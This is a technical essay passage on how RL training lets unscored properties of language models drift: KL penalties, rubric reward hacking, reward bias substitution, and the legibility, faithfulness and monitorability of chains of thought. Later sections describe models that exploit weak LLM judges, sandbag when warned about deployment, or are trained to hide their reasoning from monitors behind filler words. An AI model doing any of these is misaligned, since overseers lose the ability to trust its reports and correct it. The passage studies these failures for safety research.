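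The earlier calculation, in which training only moved probability from failures to passes, also ended at the property's share among passes. The penalty matters if something then moves the share away from 70%, because moving it back raises the objective. The gain is often small. For a policy that always passes, losing the property entirely adds $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.2$ to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.04$, this lowers the objective by 0.05, as much as a five-percentage-point drop in the pass rate. Losing a habit found in 99% of the reference policy's passes lowers the objective by 0.18, so the penalty protects that habit more strongly.

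### A fluctuating property under a restoring force

The optimal policy describes where training would settle, but not how long it takes or how much the property fluctuates on the way. The standard model for that is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which adds a pull towards some value $m$ to a random walk:

$$dX = -k(X-m)\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(X_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}\bigl(1-e^{-2kt}\bigr).$$

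Here $X$ is the level of the property, starting from a known value, and $k$ is the fraction of any departure that the pull removes per step. At first the variance grows by $\sigma^2$ per step, as in a random walk. It then levels off at $\sigma^2/2k$. For the 1% pull in the earlier example, this makes the standard deviation about seven times $\sigma$.

In the idealized update, the penalty acts like an extra advantage of $-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each output. If two styles earn equal rewards, each step shrinks any departure of their log-odds from the reference model's by a fraction $k = \eta\beta$. The table gives the resulting spread across runs, in percentage points, for the earlier case of 64 rollouts per step and $\eta = 0.01$, with half of the outputs passing and half having the property.

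| Steps | No penalty | $\beta = 0.04$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.44 |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common KL coefficient in RLVR and uses 1 as a stress test. At 0.04, the KL penalty takes about 1,700 steps to halve a departure from the reference model. It therefore hardly reduces random drift in a run of a few hundred steps, even though the optimal policy has no random drift.

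A steady push changes where the property settles. If having the property lowers the reward by $\delta$, the push and the penalty's pull balance when the property's log-odds have fallen by $\delta/\beta$, which agrees with the formula for the optimal policy. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change and makes the balance slower to reach. With a weak penalty, training may well end long before the balance is reached, and the amount of drift then depends mainly on when training stops.

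### Why real runs can go past the limit

The 70% limit assumes that the policy can adjust its responses to each prompt separately, but a network shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose nearly all passing responses to most other prompts have the property. The network may learn to produce it everywhere, and its share on our prompt could rise to 90%. Compared with 70%, this adds only 0.12 to the KL divergence on that prompt, which at $\beta = 0.04$ lowers the objective by less than 0.005. The penalty is also computed only on training prompts, so if these are all mathematics problems, it doesn't directly oppose a change in casual conversation.

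Sharing parameters can make a policy collapse even on one task. In Dymetman's smallest example, a policy writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first equals the last. Its choice of last token can depend only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over nine valid sequences. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of the probability ended up on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$, 97% was on 0, 0, 0. The same kind of policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only by passing less often. A weak penalty favours the higher pass rate, which this policy reaches most easily by repeating one token.

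Dymetman infers from this that a weak penalty can drive collapse in language models too, but calls that a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. In the toy setting, even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when $\beta$ was small, so the outcome also depends on the path gradient ascent takes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model of training, where the policy without a KL term collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. This fits the extra factor of $\pi(y)$ in a plain gradient step, which favours common outputs over equally good rare ones.

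*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to the expected-return objective and describes the KL term as only opposing that pressure. But if all passing outputs earn the same reward, every mix of them has the same expected return, so the objective can't be the whole cause.

Some training loops also reset the reference policy each round to the model that the last round produced. Substituting one round's optimal policy into the next gives

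$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta},$$

so $k$ rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$. If the unboxed version of a solution earns 0.02 more and $\beta = 0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of 1.2 in one round and by 55 in twenty. An unboxed style that began at 1% of correct answers would then make up 36% of them.

Outputs with equal rewards would still keep their relative odds if each round reached its exact optimum. In practice, each round ends with some random departure from that optimum, and the reset makes the resulting model the new reference. The property therefore follows a random walk again, with longer steps. If each round adds a spread of 2.2 points, the spread after twenty rounds is about 10 points.

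The equivalence also does not account for the path of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with using a correspondingly lower $\beta$. Both scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but resets gave significantly higher true reward. Resetting the reference is therefore not always worse than weakening the penalty, although both remove protection from unscored properties.

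### How far current recipes keep the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, put the KL penalty directly into the training loss. Many later recipes weaken it or leave it out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, describes removing it as common practice. The report's reasons are that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates and didn't cause over-optimization or instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

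Those reasons make sense if the aim is a high score. But a training run can be stable and accurate on held-out problems while a property that neither test measures drifts freely.

Some evidence suggests that even small penalties slow such changes. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries, with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with this schedule and to 0.10 without a penalty, and accuracy was about 2% higher with the schedule. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used $\beta = 0.005$ on models rewarded for their own certainty, and the penalty slowed their loss of entropy without preventing it.

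The effect in *ReToolSQL* is surprisingly large. With $\eta = 0.01$, a penalty of 0.005 should remove only about 0.2% of a departure in 40 steps. Either real updates are far larger than that idealized step, which would speed up both drift and correction, or part of the difference between the runs was due to chance.

### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays near its starting model to a considerable extent even without a KL penalty, which would make dropping the penalty matter less. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, and others by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the fine-tuned copies lost much more of their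 performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the GRPO copies kept nearly all of it. A robot-control model gave the same result.

To find out why, they built a small task that they could train to completion. They took a network that had learned to classify digits and clothing, and trained it to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by answering with a digit. Any even digit was correct for an even number, so which one the network chose was an unscored property. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing. Its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, predicted the forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, the $R^2$ of the KL divergence was 0.71.

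When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its original choices, it forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. How much the network forgot depended on its final distribution, not on the use of reinforcement learning. Training on a model's own outputs tends to lead to a distribution close to the original.

Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used negative examples from another model behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the model's own outputs contribute to the advantage, at least in that setting.

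They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy closest to the starting one. If the policy can adjust every output separately, that closest policy is the filtered model, and the share in our example would stop at 70% without any penalty. But the theorem requires a convex family of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the family is also in it. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, and the collapses in Dymetman's example show that the outcome can be very different when the family can't represent the filtered model.

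*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning forgets less, but shows in a simplified setting that fine-tuning can forget less if the initial policy has a single mode (one cluster of likely outputs). In the small experiments of *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a fine-tuned model retained 83% of its earlier performance and a model taught on its own outputs retained 95%, although both had moved almost equally far from the original. That study measured distance with a different statistic, so it doesn't directly contradict the result for KL divergence, but it does suggest that a single measure of distance can fail to capture what changed.

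A tendency to take short steps doesn't pull an unscored property back toward where it started, because nothing in an update refers to the original policy. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* mostly test abilities, which a model can keep while its formatting or tone changes a great deal. Training on its own outputs also didn't prevent Qwen3-4B from losing its boxes.

### Human anchors in self-play

Researchers ran into this problem years before RLVR, in agents that learn by playing against each other. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bots to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each bot had private values for the items. The bots first learned to imitate human negotiations, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for the value of the items they obtained, but not for the quality of their English. When both bots kept learning, their messages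 diverged from human language.

The researchers fixed this by freezing one of the two bots at the version that imitated humans, and by inserting supervised updates on human dialogues between the reinforcement-learning updates. The supervised updates moved the trained bot's language back toward human dialogue. Because the frozen bot understood only human-like messages, writing intelligible English helped the other bot get a good deal, and so affected its reward again.

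In the board game Diplomacy, the drifting property was a set of conventions for moves. Seven players compete for territory but need to cooperate along the way, so a strategy that works among copies of one agent may fail with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied the version in which players can't talk. They first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate human moves, then used it as an anchor, choosing moves with probability

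$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected value of move $a$. This is the KL-penalized optimum again, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Instead of fixing $\lambda$, they drew it from a range of values, so that the agent could plan for human-like opponents while choosing stronger moves itself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of their agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

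The anchor improved results there because the agents would face human players, who share the conventions it preserved. A KL penalty in RLVR preserves the reference policy's behavior whether or not that behavior is useful.

### Scoring the property itself

Developers who know which property they want to keep can make it part of the reward, as the strict verifier did for boxed answers. This strongly corrects drift in that property and leaves the model free to change in other ways.

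Most properties can't be checked as simply as looking for a box. For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model marks as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

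With the weaker judge, the reward rose largely because the model exploited the judge's mistakes. Among the medical criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Using a stronger judge did not protect the properties the rubric left out. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows.

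| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubric's weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and the model satisfied 42.5% of them after training, up from 27.6%. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and satisfaction fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. At those weights, the gain adds roughly 13 points of reward and the loss subtracts only 0.2. Each added fact may satisfy another criterion, so the reward pushes the model to be less concise. Longer answers also make more claims, some of them wrong, so errors may increase as answers become more complete.

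This is still a hypothesis, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each configuration only once and didn't test whether adding criteria against errors or padding would reverse the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training, which makes each one a less dependable target. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment that adds known biases to the judge, so researchers can see when a model begins to exploit them. Neither method identifies which qualities the rubric has missed.

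### When correcting one property moves another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting a single property can make others worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a learned reward model minus a length penalty. The table compares runs without the penalty to runs with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
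|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the correction a success. In the runs without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which suggests that the penalty changed them.

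Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A more direct possible explanation is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty lowers the reward for hedging whether or not the reward model scores confident answers higher. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

These runs also had a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8, or forty times $\beta$. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact ratio, but a KL penalty of that size can't do much to preserve the hedge.

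A small calculation shows how moving pressure would work. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves under the reference policy, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. Suppose also that the reward is their sum. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy shifts the two averages as the Lande equation describes, with the reward weights as selection gradients.

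| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing length from the reward stops answers from getting longer, but it doubles the rise in confidence. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for longer answers had been limiting the rise, and removing it removes that limit. If length and confidence had been uncorrelated under the reference policy, the change would not have affected confidence.

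The outcome therefore depends on the model being trained. But developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed from such a set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it uses the true reward. They construct four reference policies for which every measurement on the fixed set is identical. After training, one correction succeeds cleanly, another improves the true reward but shifts a second bias, a third shifts that second bias and does harm, and the last overcorrects.

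Their remedy is to measure the trained policy's own outputs. For each property $\phi_j$ that the correction didn't target, they compute

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb E_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb E_{\pi}[\phi_j],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on the original reward and $\pi'$ the one trained on the corrected reward. Together with the change in true reward, these differences are enough to identify the outcome. In practice, they recommend a short training run or best-of-$n$ sampling from at least two unrelated reference policies, with a report on length, confidence and sycophancy at the least. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed had reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution.

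The experiments concern learned reward models, but the argument also applies to a verifier. A developer who adds a check for boxes could compare runs with and without it on length, abstention and language mixing. Singh and colleagues found that their strict verifier didn't reduce accuracy, but that finding covers only the true reward, not those other properties.

The recommended comparison uses only averages, so it would miss a property that became more variable while its mean stayed the same. It also compares two trained policies with each other, so it would miss a property that drifted equally in both. To detect that drift, a developer has to think of the property and also measure it in the model from before training.

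## Telling the mechanisms apart: whether reasoning stays readable

A developer who finds drift in an unscored property needs to know its cause, because the remedies differ. New training tasks can end hitchhiking but leave active pressure in place, and larger batches reduce random drift but not a bias in the update rule. A single training curve rarely shows which cause is responsible, since any of the four mechanisms can make a property fall for a few hundred steps.

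### Four comparisons

The simplest comparison is to repeat a run with different random seeds. Random drift raises the property in some runs and lowers it in others. Over four times as many steps, random drift would double the spread across runs, whereas a steady push would quadruple the average change. By chance alone, five runs would all move in the same direction one time in 16, and eight runs one time in 128.

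Those odds assume that each run is equally likely to go either way, which isn't true near a limit. A neutral habit found in 98% of outputs will eventually spread to all outputs in nearly every run, so the average change across runs is a better guide here than the number of runs in which the habit rose.

Replacing the verifier with coin flips isolates the effect of the update rule, except for biases like division by length that need real differences in reward. To identify hitchhiking, a developer can add tasks on which the property no longer accompanies the trait that earns the reward. Discarding rollouts until the property is equally common among passes and failures would not distinguish hitchhiking from active pressure, because it would set the property's covariance with reward to zero and so stop both.

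The remaining comparison is to restore the property, for instance by rewarding it, and check how well the model now does on the original task. If training was actively pushing against the property, the model should do worse.

| Mechanism | Direction across seeds | With coin-flip rewards | Once the property no longer accompanies the rewarded trait | Task reward when restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
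| Random drift | Differs | Continues | Continues | Unchanged |
| Algorithmic bias | Same, from the same start | Usually continues | Continues | Unchanged |
| Hitchhiking | Same, unless the link arose by chance | Stops | Stops | Unchanged |
| Active pressure | Same | Stops | Continues | Falls |

Even a drop in pass rate that is easy to miss can make readable reasoning much less common. Suppose readable reasoning lowers the pass rate from 51% to 50%. By the equation for two competing formats, with $\eta = 0.1$, it would fall from 90% of outputs to 77% in 1,000 steps. But a comparison in which each model answers 500 problems once would probably miss the one-point difference, because the margin of error on that difference is about six percentage points.

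A fall in task reward can also mislead, because any additional reward term competes with the original one for influence over the update. As a placebo, the developer could reward some harmless property of the same text, such as British spelling, and see whether task reward falls as much.

### Lande and Arnold's regression

Often the only evidence is a record of a finished run. Biologists who study wild populations have a similar problem, and in 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a regression for it. They regress relative fitness on all the measured traits at once:

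$$w = \alpha + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_n z_n + \varepsilon, \qquad \boldsymbol\beta = \mathbf P^{-1}\mathbf s.$$

The vector $\mathbf s$ holds each trait's covariance with fitness, which mixes direct and indirect selection. The matrix $\mathbf P$ holds the traits' variances and covariances. Multiplying $\mathbf s$ by $\mathbf P^{-1}$ removes the indirect part and leaves the selection gradients. For a language model, the traits are properties of rollouts for the same prompt, and the advantage replaces fitness.

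Suppose a researcher scores rollouts for how often they check their working and how much shorthand they use. Both scores have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Checking has a covariance of 0.2 with the advantage and shorthand 0.1, so training favours both. The regression gives

$$\boldsymbol\beta = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

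Shorthand has no effect of its own and spreads only because rollouts that check their working tend to use it.

The method fails if the researcher never thought to measure checking. A regression on shorthand alone then estimates

$$\hat\beta_2 = \beta_2 + \beta_1\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h_1,h_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(h_2)} = 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1,$$

and credits shorthand with an effect that belongs to checking. The same error could hide a real cost. More data doesn't help, since the error comes from the missing trait. This is a serious weakness for reasoning text, because some of what determines success is computation inside the network that never appears in the text.

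Even measuring every trait makes it hard to separate their effects when the traits move together. If length and shorthand have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their estimated gradients is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Editing the text in an experiment avoids both problems in principle, though the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write itself.

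### Readable, faithful and monitorable reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer ignores the chain of thought, so the chain of thought has the most room to drift. Reasoning is readable, or legible, if someone can follow the text, and faithful if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define a third property, monitorability, as a monitor's ability to predict something specific about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating.

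Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. A monitor that can't read French can't use faithful reasoning written in French. But reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful to be monitorable. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out $2 \times 2 = 4$ while multiplying long numbers. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning.

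Their monitorability score, g-mean², multiplies the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike some common measures of accuracy, the score doesn't change just because a behaviour becomes rarer, which matters when comparing a model at different stages of training.

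### Mixed languages, and gibberish that came from a server

The best-known case of drifting reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the language mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

DeepSeek began training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on supervised examples of reasoning, including R1-Zero outputs that people had corrected. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it then added a reward to GRPO for staying in one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that encouraging this consistency lowered the model's performance.

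That loss of accuracy is what we would expect from active pressure, since it suggests that mixing languages helped the model a little. R1-Zero scored 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition and R1 scored 79.8%, but R1 also had the supervised examples and further stages of training, so we can't use these scores to tell how much the mixing helped. Without repeated runs or a placebo reward, it's also possible that the mixing began by chance and that any extra demand on the text would have reduced accuracy. Active pressure is the more likely explanation, but the evidence is thin.

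Worse examples seemed to follow later in 2025, when a researcher gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and had GPT-4o grade how illegible their reasoning was. Ten were reasoning models, and apart from the six Claude models, all of these sometimes wrote illegible reasoning before a legible answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek made R1 from, almost never did. The reasoning tended to become less legible as it went on, and harder questions made it less legible even after an adjustment for length.

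However, the researcher had run R1 through an outside hosting company, Targon. In 2026 another researcher repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different host, Novita. Each test used 100 questions with three answers to each.

| Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Rated 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Rated 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
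| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's version was also more accurate, particularly on questions where Targon's wrote gibberish. On questions where Targon's reasoning averaged 7 or worse, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions. The most likely explanation is that a fault in how Targon ran the model damaged both its reasoning and its answers. This is much more plausible than Novita secretly serving a better model, though no official DeepSeek version was available to confirm it.

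The original researcher found the re-run convincing and conceded that the paper doesn't properly support some of its claims. The researcher also said they should have checked each host's accuracy first, and that the grader had rated some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. Most of R1's apparent gibberish therefore isn't evidence about training. DeepSeek's own account of mixed languages in R1-Zero still stands because it doesn't depend on an outside host.

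The results for QwQ, another open reasoning model, may also hold, though the researcher wasn't certain. Cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and forcing an answer produced 36% more wrong answers, which suggests that the illegible text helped the model answer correctly. But the cut also removed whatever came afterwards, so the model lost reasoning time as well as the illegible text.

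A second measurement is more informative about training because, like GRPO, it compares answers to the same question. The researcher drew 100 answers from QwQ to each question and correlated the legibility of the reasoning with the correctness of the answer. The correlation within each question averaged 0.061, so an update on these questions would hardly have favoured either legible or illegible reasoning. Illegible reasoning could still have earned more reward earlier in training or on other problems, but there is no sign here that QwQ had found a more effective private language.

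### Nonsense tokens at high temperature

Training can produce gibberish under some conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, an autumn 2025 project from the research programme SPAR, used GRPO to train two small Qwen models that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. The project varied the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common when raised.

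In several training runs on grade-school mathematics, the output filled up with stray foreign words and fragments of code when the sampling temperature was 1.5 and the model got a small bonus for unpredictable text. Accuracy held steady or rose. Runs at 1.3, or without the bonus, produced little or no nonsense. In a longer run on about 64,000 varied problems, nonsense appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus, and the trained model still wrote some when sampled at the normal temperature of 1.

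A short calculation shows why the effect could set in so abruptly. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Suppose there is one sensible next token and 100,000 absurd ones, each a billionth as likely. Together, the absurd tokens have a 0.01% chance of being sampled at a temperature of 1, 1.2% at 1.3 and 9% at 1.5. At 1.5, a 200-token solution would contain about 18 of them, so nearly every correct solution would include some nonsense and the verifier would have almost no clean ones to reward.

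The steps that solved the problem remained legible between the nonsense tokens, which were not a code and which the models seemed to have learned to ignore. Although the text became much harder to read, a monitor looking for how the models solved the problem would have missed little.

Runs with different seeds often settled on the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". Random drift alone should have produced a different set each time. In the runs with the bonus, which directly rewarded unpredictable text, active pressure probably explains part of the result. A form of hitchhiking could explain the choice of tokens. Stray tokens that derail the reasoning will be rarer among passes, while harmless ones get credit along with the rest of a correct solution. Training at the same temperature on coin-flip rewards would test this conjecture. If the same tokens still took over, the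 verifier's verdicts could not be responsible.

The project also rewarded models for moving away from the reference policy, by giving the KL penalty a negative coefficient. This creates active pressure for change of any kind, and the models responded in the easiest way, by solving the problem in normal language and then appending hundreds of meaningless tokens. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, runs with the same kind of reward often stayed fully legible after two passes through the data. As the Price equation implies, training can't favour nonsense that the model never samples.

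Rewards for keeping to a token budget failed to produce the compressed but useful reasoning they were meant to. In one run with a 50-token budget, a model learned to write short, grammatical statements that didn't help it solve the problem, then guess the answer. The text is easy to read but doesn't show how the model reached its answer, so a readability score wouldn't detect the failure.

Pressure to write more may have a different effect. A commenter on the project described training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prediction markets, where its reasoning kept getting shorter. When the commenter penalized reasoning outside a range of about 1,000 tokens, the language became strange, and with a longer target it became complete gibberish. The commenter suspected that the model was producing harmless filler to reach the target. The logs no longer exist, so this is an anecdote, but it is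 consistent with training that pushes for length while nothing determines the content of the added text.

### Reasoning that stops affecting the answer

The price test applies most clearly to faithfulness. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. They cut each chain of thought short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If the answer is just as likely before the reasoning as after it, the reasoning has a causal importance of zero.

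Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning stands on its own. A filter first removes any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. A second model then predicts the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, the reasoning was often still readable, but it was only a vague plan in ordinary English. A model trained to answer directly did slightly better on those tasks, by 5.3 percentage points on average, while the model that reasoned was ahead by 18 points on the others. A reward based only on the answer therefore couldn't correct the decline in reasoning on tasks where reasoning wasn't needed.

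Yu and colleagues then restored the lost properties by adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could score well on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also tested a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question. The improvement remained.

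The tests found no clear penalty for keeping the property, so active pressure against it is an unlikely explanation for the decline, though a pressure too weak for these tests to detect remains possible. Another experiment supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on written reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 or 512 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63 across the larger sets of examples. But the examples also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of restoring the property.

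The other three mechanisms are harder to tell apart. The almost even split between rises and falls doesn't establish random drift, because it comes from different tasks rather than repeated runs of one task. The starting level also predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, so the tasks didn't drift freely from a common starting point. Both measures fell on average in the eight tasks chosen for fine-tuning, but Yu and colleagues had picked those tasks because they ended near zero. Repeating each task with several seeds would show whether its reasoning declines every time or only sometimes.

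### Monitorability during long training runs

The main evidence for frontier models comes from two OpenAI training runs, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, in which Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly level, although it fell noticeably in the middle of the Codex Max run. The changes largely followed the length of the reasoning, since longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more information.

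In the o3 run, monitorability fell on three artificial tests. Two of them, based on the question sets GPQA and DAFT, add a hint to a multiple-choice question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. The model's reasoning on those questions had become shorter, and Guan and colleagues think this explains the fall. If so, monitorability fell as a side effect of the change in length, but the measurements don't show why the reasoning became shorter.

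The third fall turned out to be a measurement error. In that test, the model is told that it won't be deployed if it shows dangerous knowledge, and a monitor is then scored on whether it can tell when the model deliberately answers wrongly. As training went on, the model almost stopped giving deliberate wrong answers. The analysis kept every question on which the warning appeared to increase wrong answers, including those where the increase was due to chance. On those questions, the monitor had no deliberate wrong answers to find, but its score was lowered for not finding any.

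Guan and colleagues fixed the problem by splitting the 30 samples in each condition. They used 60% to decide whether a question showed a real effect and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600, too few questions qualified to give a reliable result, and the apparent decline disappeared. An unscored property can seem to drift because the behaviour needed to measure it has become rare.

Guan and colleagues also trained models about the size of o4-mini with rewards for hiding their reasoning, to check that their tests could detect a real loss. One reward favoured reasoning that made later actions hard to predict. Monitorability collapsed, at first mainly because the model wrote much less. It kept falling after the length levelled off, as the reasoning turned into single filler words such as "Weasel". A narrower reward penalized three topics and caused a small decline on only one of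 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training.

These deliberate failures show that strong active pressure can destroy monitorability and that the tests would detect the loss. The ordinary runs show no comparable loss, but with only one run of each model, we can't distinguish weak pressure from chance. Either could explain the dip in Codex Max. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists drift from gradient noise as a possible threat and stresses that the findings represent only two data points. In April 2026 the company added monitorability results to the system cards of models from o3 to GPT-5.4 and said it would report them for future frontier reasoning models. These results can reveal a decline between models but not its cause, because the models differ in too many ways.

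Smaller experiments suggest that the early rise depends on what the model trains on. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on different kinds of problem for 800 steps. The table gives the average change in g-mean² across both models. The early column compares the best result in the first 300 steps with the original model, and the late column gives any further gain over that best result.

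| Training problems | Early change | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Taking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates the early gains. If a model's monitorability didn't change and researchers measured it six times with a standard error of 0.03, the highest value would exceed the true value by 0.04 on average. The 0.06 gain measured for science is therefore weak evidence of any real gain. Science training also clearly reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's monitorability on code and on the deliberate-failure test. The larger gains are more convincing. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training after other training also raised the peak score, from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model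 and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other.

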